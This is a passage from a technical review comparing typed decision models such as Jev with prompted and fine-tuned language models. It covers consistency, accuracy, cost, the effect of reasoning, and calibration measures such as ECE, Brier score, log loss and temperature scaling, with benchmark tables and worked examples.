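| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Narrower event more likely than the broader one by over 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | – |

Jev was the most coherent of the three, but its errors were still about five times as large as variation between identical requests would produce. They were largest when its confidence was low. Jev also tended to favor "yes" answers when asked about one label at a time, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A developer who asked about each support team separately could easily find two teams above the threshold.

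The two methods for Qwen erred in opposite directions, so much of the incoherence came from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. They also ran Qwen without reasoning, and they cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite summed to almost exactly one. We can therefore infer little about language models in general from Jev's lead over one of them. Coherence alone is also easy to achieve, since a model that gave every label one third and every pair of labels two thirds would pass all these tests without reading the text.

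To prevent the contradiction at the refund desk, the program should send the question once, store 0.62 and calculate the other probability as 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so that both branches use the same number. For options that exclude one another, a Choice question makes the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities can still be wrong, as GPT-6 Luna's answers about the bags were.

A developer can also ask both ways on purpose and treat a large gap as a warning. Liu and colleagues asked whether a text contained made-up content and, separately, whether it was factual. In 91% of comparisons between a wrong decision and a right one, the wrong decision had the larger gap. This is partly unavoidable, because when two answers contradict each other, one must be wrong. The check requires a second question, and it misses every case where the model makes the same mistake both ways.

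## Accuracy on single decisions

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match a reference label, usually one assigned by people. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since it can give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. Which kind of model is most accurate depends largely on whether the developer has labelled examples of the task. Without them, it depends on whether the model can find the answer in the state or has to calculate or remember it.

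### Swapping Jev into published research

Many research papers train a classifier for one task and publish its score on a fixed test. To find out how many of these classifiers a typed decision model could replace, Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from computational linguistics conferences and chose 24. They replaced each paper's model with Jev 1.13 and kept the paper's test data and scoring, which gave them scores on 46 English test sets. For each task, they wrote a question based on the paper's label definitions and finalized it before sending Jev any test items.

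Jev counts as a replacement if its score is no more than 0.5 points below the published one, on a scale of 0 to 100. A test set can appear in several rows of the table.

| Test sets | Jev replaced the paper's method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| Method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |

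Jev therefore did well mainly against methods that, like Jev, had no labelled examples to learn from. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the published score and cost about $0.05 per 1,000 items. It beat the paper's prompted language model, or came within 0.5 points of it, on 22 of 30 test sets. But some of the papers date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

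The overall share of 12 in 46 may be too pessimistic for ordinary tasks, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the papers as likely hard cases. They also sent the same requests to Clef, the Decisions API and Microsoft-Decision-1, and all three mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets as Jev.

Jev scored below the paper's method on 34 test sets. For 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the lower score to an annotation rule that the label's name does not state. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Support desks also have such rules, and staff may, for example, send every double charge that involves two licences to account management, although the team's name does not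 indicate this.

The count of 18 is approximate, since a language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them. To test the explanation, Šuppa and Kopčan expanded Jev's questions with sentences that state the rules. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, so the missing rules matter, but one sentence about a rule supplies only a small part of what a classifier learns from examples.

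Long lists of labels cause a different problem. One task is to match a text to one of 737 techniques for attacking computer systems. Jev's first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for the trained method. Jev has only each technique's name and description, whereas the trained method has learned from texts that describe the techniques being used.

In one case, rounding alone reduced Jev's score to 0, although its top answer was right for 92.6% of the requests. The paper's method keeps every intention that might be right, and the score is how often only one remains. The method needs the right intention to have a probability above zero in at least 99% of cases. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals and gave the right intention zero in 1.8% of cases, so the method had to keep all the intentions for every request.

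### What 500 labels can buy

Šuppa and Kopčan then tried different approaches to match the paper's method on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. Most approaches could use 500 labelled training examples, plus several hundred more for choosing the best version. The researchers measured how much of the gap between prompted Jev and the paper's method each approach closed.

| Approach | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it caught up | Cost of building it |
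|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with calibration | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Jev with calibration and optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

Calibration here mostly means correcting for labels that Jev picks too often or too rarely. The search for better questions works as follows:

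1. A language model writes many alternative questions about the task.
2. Jev answers all of them for 400 labelled examples.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns to predict the right label from Jev's probabilities.
4. The language model studies the best questions and the worst mistakes, then proposes new questions. This step runs four times.

A question can be useful even if its answer is not the label. For ticket routing, the search might select "Does the customer mention a charge?" and "Can the customer log in?", and the regression would estimate how much weight to give each answer. The search took 11 minutes, but the developer again has a small trained classifier with a fixed set of labels, and Jev supplies its inputs.

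The 95% interval for the 72% is wide, from 41% to 97%. The researchers had also developed the search on eight of the 13 tasks, including their test items, which could have inflated the result, but the median on the five tasks they added later was also 72%. The lead over the encoder is less secure, because the two approaches scored nearly the same when the researchers pooled the tasks on which the encoder trained properly. On six tasks, fine-tuning the open language model was clearly better than optimising the questions, and it was clearly worse on none. Fine-tuning took about an hour on one Nvidia H100, but somebody has to write the training code and run the finished model.

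### Typed decision models against language models

Most developers start without labels, so they must choose between a typed decision model and a prompted language model. The broadest comparison, *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 30 models. Its main test has 78,362 questions from 87 tasks, such as spotting phishing emails or deciding whether a code change fixes a fault. Commercial language models wrote a probability for each option, while the researchers took a readout from the open-weight ones. The table shows some of the results.

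| Model | How it answered | Accuracy | Median delay | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Brief reasoning | 81.1% | 2.3 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Brief reasoning | 80.1% | 2.2 s | $15.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Writing, no reasoning | 77.4% | 1.4 s | $2.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Readout | 73.9% | 0.06 s | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Typed decision model | 73.0% | 0.23 s | 316 GPU-seconds |
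| Jev 1.13 | Typed decision model | 72.6% | 0.32 s | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Writing, no reasoning | 71.2% | 1.3 s | $0.14 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Typed decision model | 70.9% | 0.30 s | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | Typed decision model | 68.6% | 0.14 s | $0.11 |

Jev is about as accurate as a small commercial language model and clearly less accurate than the large ones. Reasoning cannot explain the whole difference, because even without reasoning GPT-6 Sol scored almost five points higher than Jev. Larger models probably also contain more knowledge and make better decisions in a single pass.

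Opus led Jev by 16 to 18 percentage points on code, structured data and forecasting. Opus got 61.6% of the forecasting questions right and Jev got 44.1%. One forecasting task is to predict which of three commodities (two kinds of crude oil and natural gas) will rise most in price over the next 90 days. Opus led by less than two points on retrieval, where the model judges whether a text is relevant to a query. On safety questions, Jev scored half a point higher than Opus but four points lower than GPT-6 Astra. A support desk that mostly sorts tickets would lose less accuracy by choosing Jev than these averages suggest.

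GPT-6 Luna did better when it wrote its answer than when it used the Decisions API. The difference was greatest on subjective judgements, where it scored 69.0% with written answers and 38.3% through the API. By contrast, Microsoft-Decision-1 was 5.6 points more accurate than a readout of its base model, Qwen3.5-9B.

*System1-Arena* also includes 6,943 questions about single steps that agents had taken, such as which action should come next or whether the task is finished. Jev got 67.8% right, GPT-6 Luna 69.1% and Gemma 4 31B 71.3%. The two language models nearly always answered, but Jev returned no answer to 13.2% of the questions, and these count as errors. Jev's lower score may therefore come from requests it couldn't process rather than from poor judgement.

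The small language model scored higher on a second broad benchmark. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 configurations on 10,938 questions in English and Chinese. Jev scored 78.4% and GPT-6 Luna, again without reasoning, scored 80.9%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks and neither lead is large, so the choice between these two models should depend on the developer's own cases.

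In medicine, finance and law, the best typed decision model was three to six points behind the best language model. GPT-6 Luna came first or second in all three subjects without reasoning, which suggests that the typed decision models trailed because they lack specialist knowledge. On long documents, where the state contains the evidence, the two most accurate configurations were both typed decision models. One of them, SII-Decision-27B, is Duan and colleagues' own model.

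The decision model Jev was nearly as accurate as large language models at classifying customer calls, but it did worse as a judge. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), Jev classified 75.5% of cases correctly, compared with 75.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 78.6% for Qwen3.8-27B. As a judge, Jev had a kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, of 0.38, while two language models reached 0.56 and 0.64. In Subramanian's tests, the open decision model Kev-4B was also less accurate than Claude Haiku 5.5 on all five benchmarks that involve choosing the best reply, scoring 55.2% to Haiku's 76.2% on one of them.

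### What reasoning adds

The comparisons so far mix differences between models with differences in how they answer. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen and colleagues tested two ways of answering on the same untuned model, which had 27 billion parameters. It answered questions with newly invented rules and labels by readout and by majority vote over four runs of reasoning. On one set of questions, it got 87.5% right by readout and 96.8% with reasoning. When the two answers differed, the answer from reasoning was correct 90% of the time.

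This set probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those to which GPT-6 Astra independently gave the same answer. This filter favours questions whose answer a model can derive step by step. Four runs also cost four times as much as one. On eight sources with human labels, a single run of reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 73.2% to 76.0%, a much smaller gain.

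Reasoning helps most with exact calculation. On questions that require comparing dates or numbers, readouts of three models got 56% to 66% right, and the same models got 98% to 100% right with reasoning. Duan and colleagues found the same for division to the nearest whole number, where Qwen3.8-27B improved from 53% to 98% with reasoning. Jev was exactly right only 44% of the time but within one of the right number 97% of the time. A single pass seems to be enough for a good estimate but not for an exact answer.

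If a developer knows in advance that a decision depends on a date, as with the licence cancelled a day too late, code can do the subtraction and provide most of this gain without having the model reason. Reasoning is worth using when the calculation differs from ticket to ticket, or when the model must first work out which rule applies.

On other tasks, reasoning adds little. Duan and colleagues found almost no gain on long documents. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, possibly because the task requires little calculation and reasoning gives the model more chances to reject the obvious answer. On a public benchmark of 13 human-labelled tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 74.4% to 72.8%.

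The amount of reasoning matters as well. Li and Wagle tried several limits with their 4-billion-parameter model on the published JevBench questions:

| Limit on reasoning | Accuracy | Estimated cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | $30 |
| 512 tokens | 84.8% | $137 |
| 1,024 tokens | 89.2% | $194 |
| 2,048 tokens | 91.8% | $287 |

The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.4% right by writing only its answer, at $2,477 per million, so reasoning with a small model was the cheaper way to gain ten points. But a very low limit on reasoning can reduce accuracy. In *System1-Arena*, the accuracy of the open model DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3% when its reasoning was cut off after 128 tokens, presumably because it had to answer before it had finished reasoning.

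The main drawback of reasoning is delay. Gemma 4 31B took 7.38 seconds per decision with reasoning and 40.6 milliseconds with the readout. Chen and colleagues estimate that a million decisions would occupy a chip for about 706 hours with reasoning and 12.6 hours without. A seven-second delay hardly matters to a customer waiting for an email, but twenty such decisions in a row would take almost two and a half minutes, compared with less than a second for the readout.

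### Classifiers trained on the task

A much smaller model trained on labelled examples can beat all of these models. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) sent the same questions to typed decision models and language models. They also trained classifiers on separate examples of each task. Their main classifier is DeBERTa, an encoder with less than half a billion parameters.

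| Model | Workflow decisions | 150 intentions | 77 banking intentions | Six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the task | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 75.6% |
| Simple regression, trained on the task | 70.2% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, writing its answer | 74.1% | 94.2% | 82.1% | 57.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 60.4% |
| DeBERTa, not trained on the task | 41.1% | 50.7% | 68.3% | 49.0% |

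The bottom row shows why models that need no training are appealing. Without labels for the task, DeBERTa was far behind Jev. But even a simple regression on numerical summaries of the texts, once trained on labels, beat Jev by more than 11 points on the banking questions.

A trained classifier partly learns how a particular group assigned its labels. The workflow labels come from a language model that repeats its own earlier answers only about 73.5% of the time, so DeBERTa's 79.3% partly measures how well it imitates that model. In another dataset, the emotion labels for social media posts come from their hashtags. Decider-2b, an open decision model trained partly on that dataset, got 80.3% right, and Jev got 50.4%. On the Reddit comments in the table, which people labelled, decider-2b scored 61.8%, about the same as Jev. A classifier that learns the labellers' habits is useful to a company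 that wants its own rules followed, provided the old labels were right.

Labeled training data can't make up for evidence missing from the text. Rafe and Das tested whether models could predict if an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. DeBERTa was right 59.2% of the time after training and Jev 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In Rafe and Das's tests, Qwen3.6-27B initially scored only 68.3% on the 150-intention requests. The scoring program had rejected 160 of 600 replies because they included the option's description after its code. When Rafe and Das accepted these replies, accuracy rose to 90.7%. Reading some of the replies can help a developer tell whether a surprisingly low score reflects the model's judgement or the format of its answers.

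An earlier paper, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026), compared three encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old, at January 2026 prices. Claude scored highest on film reviews, with 96.5 against 94.8 for the best encoder. The encoders led on news topics, by 94.6 to 91.4, and on encyclopedia categories, by 99.4 to 98.8. The best scores on short phrases from reviews were level.

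The encoders cost $5 to $33 per million requests, and the language models cost $192 to $2,702. Typed decision models have since closed much of this price gap, as Jev costs about $50 per million short requests. The encoders' figures exclude the cost of labelling their training data, which ranged from 25,000 to 560,000 examples per encoder. The encoders weren't always faster, as two of the three, running on ordinary processors, took longer than GPT-4o on the long film reviews.

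### Learning from an agent's own decisions

A company whose agent already works has another source of labels, the record of what the agent did. Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026), in *TabAgent*, use such records to replace a repeated language model call with a small classifier. Their main example is tool shortlisting, in which an agent with hundreds of tools picks the few it may need for a task. The method has four steps:

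1. The agent runs as usual with its language model, and the developer saves the successful runs.
2. Language models write code that extracts useful facts from these records, such as the agent's latest thought, the number of steps so far, and whether a tool often appears together with those already in use.
3. A set of decision trees learns from these facts which tools the successful runs used. Training takes about 45 seconds.
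4. The trees replace the language model for this one decision, and the rest of the agent stays the same.

The classifier replaced a language model call that sent about 21,000 tokens to GPT-5.4, took 7.5 seconds and cost $0.052. The classifier takes 2.7 milliseconds and costs a tiny fraction of a cent. In tests with five apps, its top nine tools included 92% to 100% of those that successful runs had used. When it could list only as many tools as the run had needed, it found 66% to 96% of them, depending on the app. A fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters did better on four of the five apps, but it was at least 100 times slower and more expensive.

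These figures mostly measure how well the classifier imitates GPT-5.4. Levy and colleagues also tested it in a running agent, which completed 27.1% of its tasks when the classifier chose the shortlist and 29.2% when GPT-5.4 did. But the test had only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19 points worse with the classifier to 17 points better.

The saved runs also limit what the classifier can learn. It inherits the language model's biases and is unsuitable for a new kind of task that the runs don't cover. In one environment, it needed 118 saved runs to reach 90% of its full accuracy. Its advantage also depends on the decision. When it chose which of 12 language models should handle a request, it picked a successful one 71% of the time, compared with 70% for always using the best single model.

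Small language models can do this kind of routing without any records, though not very well so far. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, required 85% accuracy and 95% of answers within two seconds. No model met both requirements. Qwen2.5-3B, the best model they ran on their own hardware, was 79.3% accurate and typically took about a second. The test used only 60 different prompts, and the models are now old.

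### When the price difference matters

Published estimates of how much Jev saves vary widely. On the customer calls, classification cost $0.09 per 1,000 requests with Jev and $0.29 with GPT-6 Luna, about three times as much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, Gemini cost 325 times as much, and the language models took 30 to 220 times as long. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies, reports no cost advantage over Luna at OpenAI's batch prices, which are discounted for work that can wait.

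Much of the variation in the saving probably comes from output, which is free with Jev. The saving is small against a cheap language model that writes a few tokens, but grows with the model's price and the length of its answer. The launch claim of a hundredfold cost advantage is fair against Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about 200 times as much as Jev in *System1-Arena*, but not against a small language model that gives a short answer.

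Improving a typed decision model's answers can also eliminate its cost savings. Subramanian found that Haiku cost only two to four times as much as Kev-4B at Jev's price. Asking Kev-4B to check each reply against a checklist raised its accuracy on one benchmark to 81.1%, above Haiku's 73.9%. But a language model had to write the checklist, and the total cost was then about the same as Haiku's.

The length of the state affects delay more than price. Duan and colleagues found that hosted Jev answered in less than a second on average, even with 16,000 tokens of input. They also ran decision models with 27 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards. These were faster than Jev on short inputs but slower above about 2,000 tokens, and they took several seconds on the longest inputs.

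At the prices in *System1-Arena*, a desk that handles 1,000 tickets a day with one request per ticket would pay about 5 cents a day for Jev, $2.83 for GPT-6 Sol and $10.38 for Claude Opus 5.5. Sol would cover its extra price by preventing one wrong $100 refund a month. Price matters more for a recruiter who scores 6,000 candidates for every open role, or for a workflow with hundreds of decisions per ticket. At 200 requests per ticket, the desk would pay about $10 a day for Jev and more than $2,000 for Opus.

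## Calibration: whether the probabilities can be believed

The refund desk pays automatically when the model gives a probability of at least 0.90 that a customer wants a refund. Whether this rule is sensible depends on how often such answers are right, which overall accuracy does not show. If 93 of every 100 customers whose tickets score 0.93 want a refund, the developer can trust that probability. If only 70 do, the desk makes 30 mistakes per 100 tickets instead of the expected 7, over four times as many.

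Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, define calibration for the model's top answer. If C is the probability of that answer, the model is calibrated when, for every value c,

P(the answer is right | C = c) = c

Calibration describes groups of answers and does not show whether any single answer is right. It applies to the probability, not the separate confidence value that Jev returns. With k options and a top probability of p, the confidence value is (kp − 1)/(k − 1), so a probability of 0.70 among four options gives a confidence of 0.60.

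### A calibrated model that cannot sort tickets

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.70 on every ticket, and 70% of its answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the desk cannot use its probabilities to choose which tickets staff should read. The program would act on every answer at a threshold of 0.60 and on none at 0.80. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for this model and 1 for a model that separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

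Suppose another model gives 0.60 to all its right answers and 0.55 to all its wrong ones. Its calibration is terrible, but a developer who notices the pattern can replace 0.60 with 1 and 0.55 with 0. A similar replacement wouldn't help the first model, because it gives the same number to all its answers, right or wrong.

*PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether conferences will accept papers, contains a milder case of the first problem. After recalibration, Jev's probabilities of acceptance never rose above about 60%, so nobody could use them to identify likely acceptances.

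### Scoring ten refund decisions

In this invented example, a model decides whether each of ten customers wants a refund.

| Ticket | Answer | Probability | Right? | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | Refund | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 3 | No refund | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 4 | Refund | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 5 | Refund | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.223 |
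| 6 | No refund | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 7 | Refund | 0.80 | No | 0.64 | 1.609 |
| 8 | No refund | 0.60 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 9 | Refund | 0.60 | No | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 10 | No refund | 0.60 | No | 0.36 | 0.916 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins with similar probabilities. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean probability, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

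ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean probability_b|

All four answers at 0.90 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Two of the three answers at 0.80 are correct, a gap of 0.133, and one of the three at 0.60 is correct, a gap of 0.267. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.16.

The Brier score doesn't use bins, and it can also serve as a training penalty. For yes/no questions, it is the average of the squared errors (p − a)², where p is the answer's probability and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Here it is 1.64 / 10 = 0.164. With more than two options, researchers usually add up the squared errors for every option, so the worst possible score is 2.

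Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability assigned to the correct answer. Here it is 0.482. Confident mistakes receive the largest penalties, with 4.6 for a wrong answer given a probability of 0.99 and infinity for one given 1.00. Jev's rounding to two decimals produces infinite penalties by turning small probabilities into zeros, so researchers replace the zeros with a small number before calculating log loss.

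The next table compares this model with one that is also right on seven of the ten tickets but always gives 0.70.

| Measure | Model above | Always 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.611 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The useless model looks perfect if ECE is the only measure. *JUCAL* (2026) warns of the same problem with a classifier that ignores its input. The Brier score and log loss also depend on discrimination, so a comparison of models should include at least one of them.

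### What a good average can hide

With only ten tickets, an ECE of 0.16 is no evidence of poor calibration. Three answers cannot be right exactly 80% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap. If it gave the same ten probabilities, its ECE would average 0.18 by chance. Sharma and colleagues estimate this chance level for each test by simulating outcomes 200 times, and report how many times larger the measured ECE is.

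Wide bins have the opposite effect. If one bin holds the answers at both 0.80 and 0.90, six of its seven answers are right, or 86%, and their mean probability is also 86%. The two errors cancel, and the ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.08 although no answer has changed. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) found that popular recalibration methods left models less calibrated than researchers had reported, and binning can hide such errors.

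Errors can cancel out between groups of customers too. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to 500 answers about private customers, of which 98% are right, and to 500 about business customers, of which 82% are right. Overall, 90% are right and the calibration looks perfect, but 18% of the answers about business customers are wrong, nearly twice the expected 10%. Poor calibration on a rare category such as fraud can also go unnoticed, because the category barely affects the average. A developer can find these problems only by calculating the calibration error separately for each group, with enough labelled tickets in each.

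### How well calibrated are typed decision models?

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* is the largest test so far and tests Jev 1.13 on 37 datasets. It also reports results for readouts of two general-purpose language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. The table gives the ECE over all answers of each type.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
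| Choice, 22 datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question per text, 8 datasets | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Several yes/no questions per text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's Choice result is good, but three large datasets supply 63% of the answers behind it. On individual datasets, the error was as high as 0.165 for sentence comparisons, mostly in African languages, and 0.279 for emotions in social media posts. When every dataset with a Choice or yes/no question counts equally, Jev and Qwen are nearly level, with errors of 0.074 and 0.075. Jev was usually overconfident, especially on tasks where its accuracy was low.

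On single yes/no questions, Jev gave "yes" slightly too little probability. In a dataset that includes attempts to slip malicious instructions into a model's input, Jev caught only half of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. That threshold was too high, since Jev ranked nearly all of the attacks above the harmless texts (AUROC 0.982).

When researchers asked many yes/no questions about one text, Jev erred in the opposite direction. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.21, but the right answer was "yes" only 4% of the time. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot take into account that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text. Fitting thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised its F1 on unfair contract clauses from 0.50 to 0.75. The right threshold for a yes/no question may therefore not be 0.5.

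Some of these datasets are old and public, and Jev may have been trained on them, which could make its calibration look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new texts. On their main questions, Jev was underconfident throughout, so even the direction of its error depends on the task. Its probabilities also failed to reflect missing information. When the researchers removed the customer's plan from the support tickets, two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89.

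Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on 365 questions whose true probabilities follow from the text. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average with yes/no questions and by 0.24 with a choice between "true" and "false". Zhou and colleagues found a similar result for Jev 1.13 in tests on bags of tokens, and found that version 1.14 had largely fixed the problem.

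Confident estimates can also be wrong on specialist material. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), Jev estimated how likely each of 19,513 sentences was to contain an error. Almost two thirds of the sentences fell in the lowest bin, where the average estimate was 0.4% but 17% of sentences contained errors. A hospital that skipped those sentences would miss about 2,000 errors. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.13 and 0.35 for Jev on three collections of movement-sensor readings, although every answer was one of the permitted activities.

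*System1-Arena* lets readers compare many systems by their Brier scores. Chen and colleagues calculated these scores over all options, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, brief reasoning | 0.232 |
| GPT-6 Sol, writing | 0.340 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 0.343 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.349 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 0.369 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | 0.424 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing | 0.461 |
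| Gemma 4 31B, readout | 0.474 |

Gemma was slightly more accurate than Jev but had a much worse Brier score because it gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. The Decisions API had a better Brier score than the same model writing its answers, though it was right less often. But large language models gave the best probabilities, partly because they make fewer mistakes.

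In *SO-Arena*, Li and colleagues score reliability by whether a model's answers stay the same when the options are reordered and whether it can detect that the right option is missing. Jev 1.14 was one of the two most reliable of 18 decision models on this score and sixth in performance. The score does not establish whether a model's probabilities are calibrated. The missing-option test measures discrimination, so a model could pass it with probabilities that are all too high.

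*OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, reports newer results for Jev 1.14. Jev's ECE averaged 0.045 across the datasets, compared with 0.21 for Gemma 4 31B. On abstract visual puzzles, Jev was overconfident on average, but only 2.6% of its answers with a probability of 0.90 or more were wrong.

### How well calibrated are language models?

A program can get a confidence score from a language model in three ways. It can read the probability of the chosen option, ask the model to state its confidence, or run the model several times and count how often the answers agree.

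*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* cites earlier research in which option probabilities were often reasonably well calibrated after a model's original training on text, but tended to get worse after later training to follow instructions and please human raters. Current models still have this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of AnyJev, the uncorrected readouts of five open models had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.28. Training for decisions can reverse some of the decline. For example, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a Brier score of 0.369 in *System1-Arena*, compared with 0.461 for the model Microsoft built it from.

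Some LLM readouts are better calibrated than a typed decision model on some tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* compared calibration on political science tasks. GPT-6 Luna's option probabilities had a higher expected calibration error than Jev's on all eight reading tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was better calibrated than Jev on the four tasks that compare two texts, but worse on three of the four that assign a label.

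Stated confidence is a number that the model writes as text. Studies from 2023, cited by both Chen and colleagues and Rafe and Das, found that in models trained on human preferences, these numbers can be better calibrated than option probabilities but still tend to be too high. Results for current models vary widely. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev and two frontier language models extract facts from police reports of car crashes. One language model was well calibrated as delivered, but Jev and the other were not.

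Words may work better than numbers. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, found that language models use phrases such as "likely" more consistently than exact probabilities. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, their method works as follows:

1. The language model lists yes/no factors that matter, such as stable employment.
2. It describes the likelihood of approval for up to 256 combinations of factors, using seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
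3. An algorithm finds a number for each phrase and a weight for each factor that together fit these responses.
4. For a new applicant, the program calculates the probability from the weights.

This produces a consistent formula that an expert can inspect and edit. But the algorithm learns from the language model's judgments rather than from loan repayments, so it cannot correct those that are wrong.

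Developers can also train a language model to state its confidence more accurately. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.90 earns 0.99 points, a wrong one at 0.90 loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 0.50 loses 0.25. When an answer is likely to be wrong, the model therefore scores better on average by stating low confidence than high confidence.

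Agreement among repeated runs often adds little to the option probabilities, though it seems more objective. If the model writes only a letter and draws it at random according to those probabilities, counting votes is a slow way to estimate them. Roitman calculates that this takes about 100 runs for a precision of 0.10 and 10,000 for 0.01. An option with an inflated probability of 0.999 will also win almost every vote, so any effect of post-training on the option probabilities carries over to the votes. Runs with reasoning can differ more, and He and colleagues cite earlier work in which voting over them improved calibration.

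Reasoning can make a readout more accurate but less well calibrated. In *System1-Arena*, up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between them grew from 11 to 22 points, and the Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430, probably because the readout comes after the reasoning has already reached a conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5, which stated its confidence after brief reasoning, had the best Brier score, so reasoning does not have to make the probabilities worse.

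For sorting cases, discrimination matters more than any of these errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared how well Jev and GPT-6 separate their own right answers from their wrong ones. They were almost level on two of three judging tasks, but on the third, JudgeBench, GPT-6 had an AUROC of 0.91 and Jev 0.75. This puts Jev at a disadvantage on such tasks, since recalibration can do little to close the gap.

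### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. It uses a single number, the temperature T, and this is not the setting that controls random draws when a model writes text. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer collects cases with known answers and the model's scores for every option. If a hosted model returns only probabilities, their logarithms serve as scores.
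2. The program divides every score by a trial value of T and applies softmax again.
3. It calculates the log loss of the new probabilities.
4. It repeats this for other values of T and keeps the one with the lowest log loss.
5. The developer checks that value on other labelled cases before using it on new ones.

*Beveridge* (2026), a report on a family of open decision models, tries eight temperatures between 0.5 and 3 and chooses one for each type of question.

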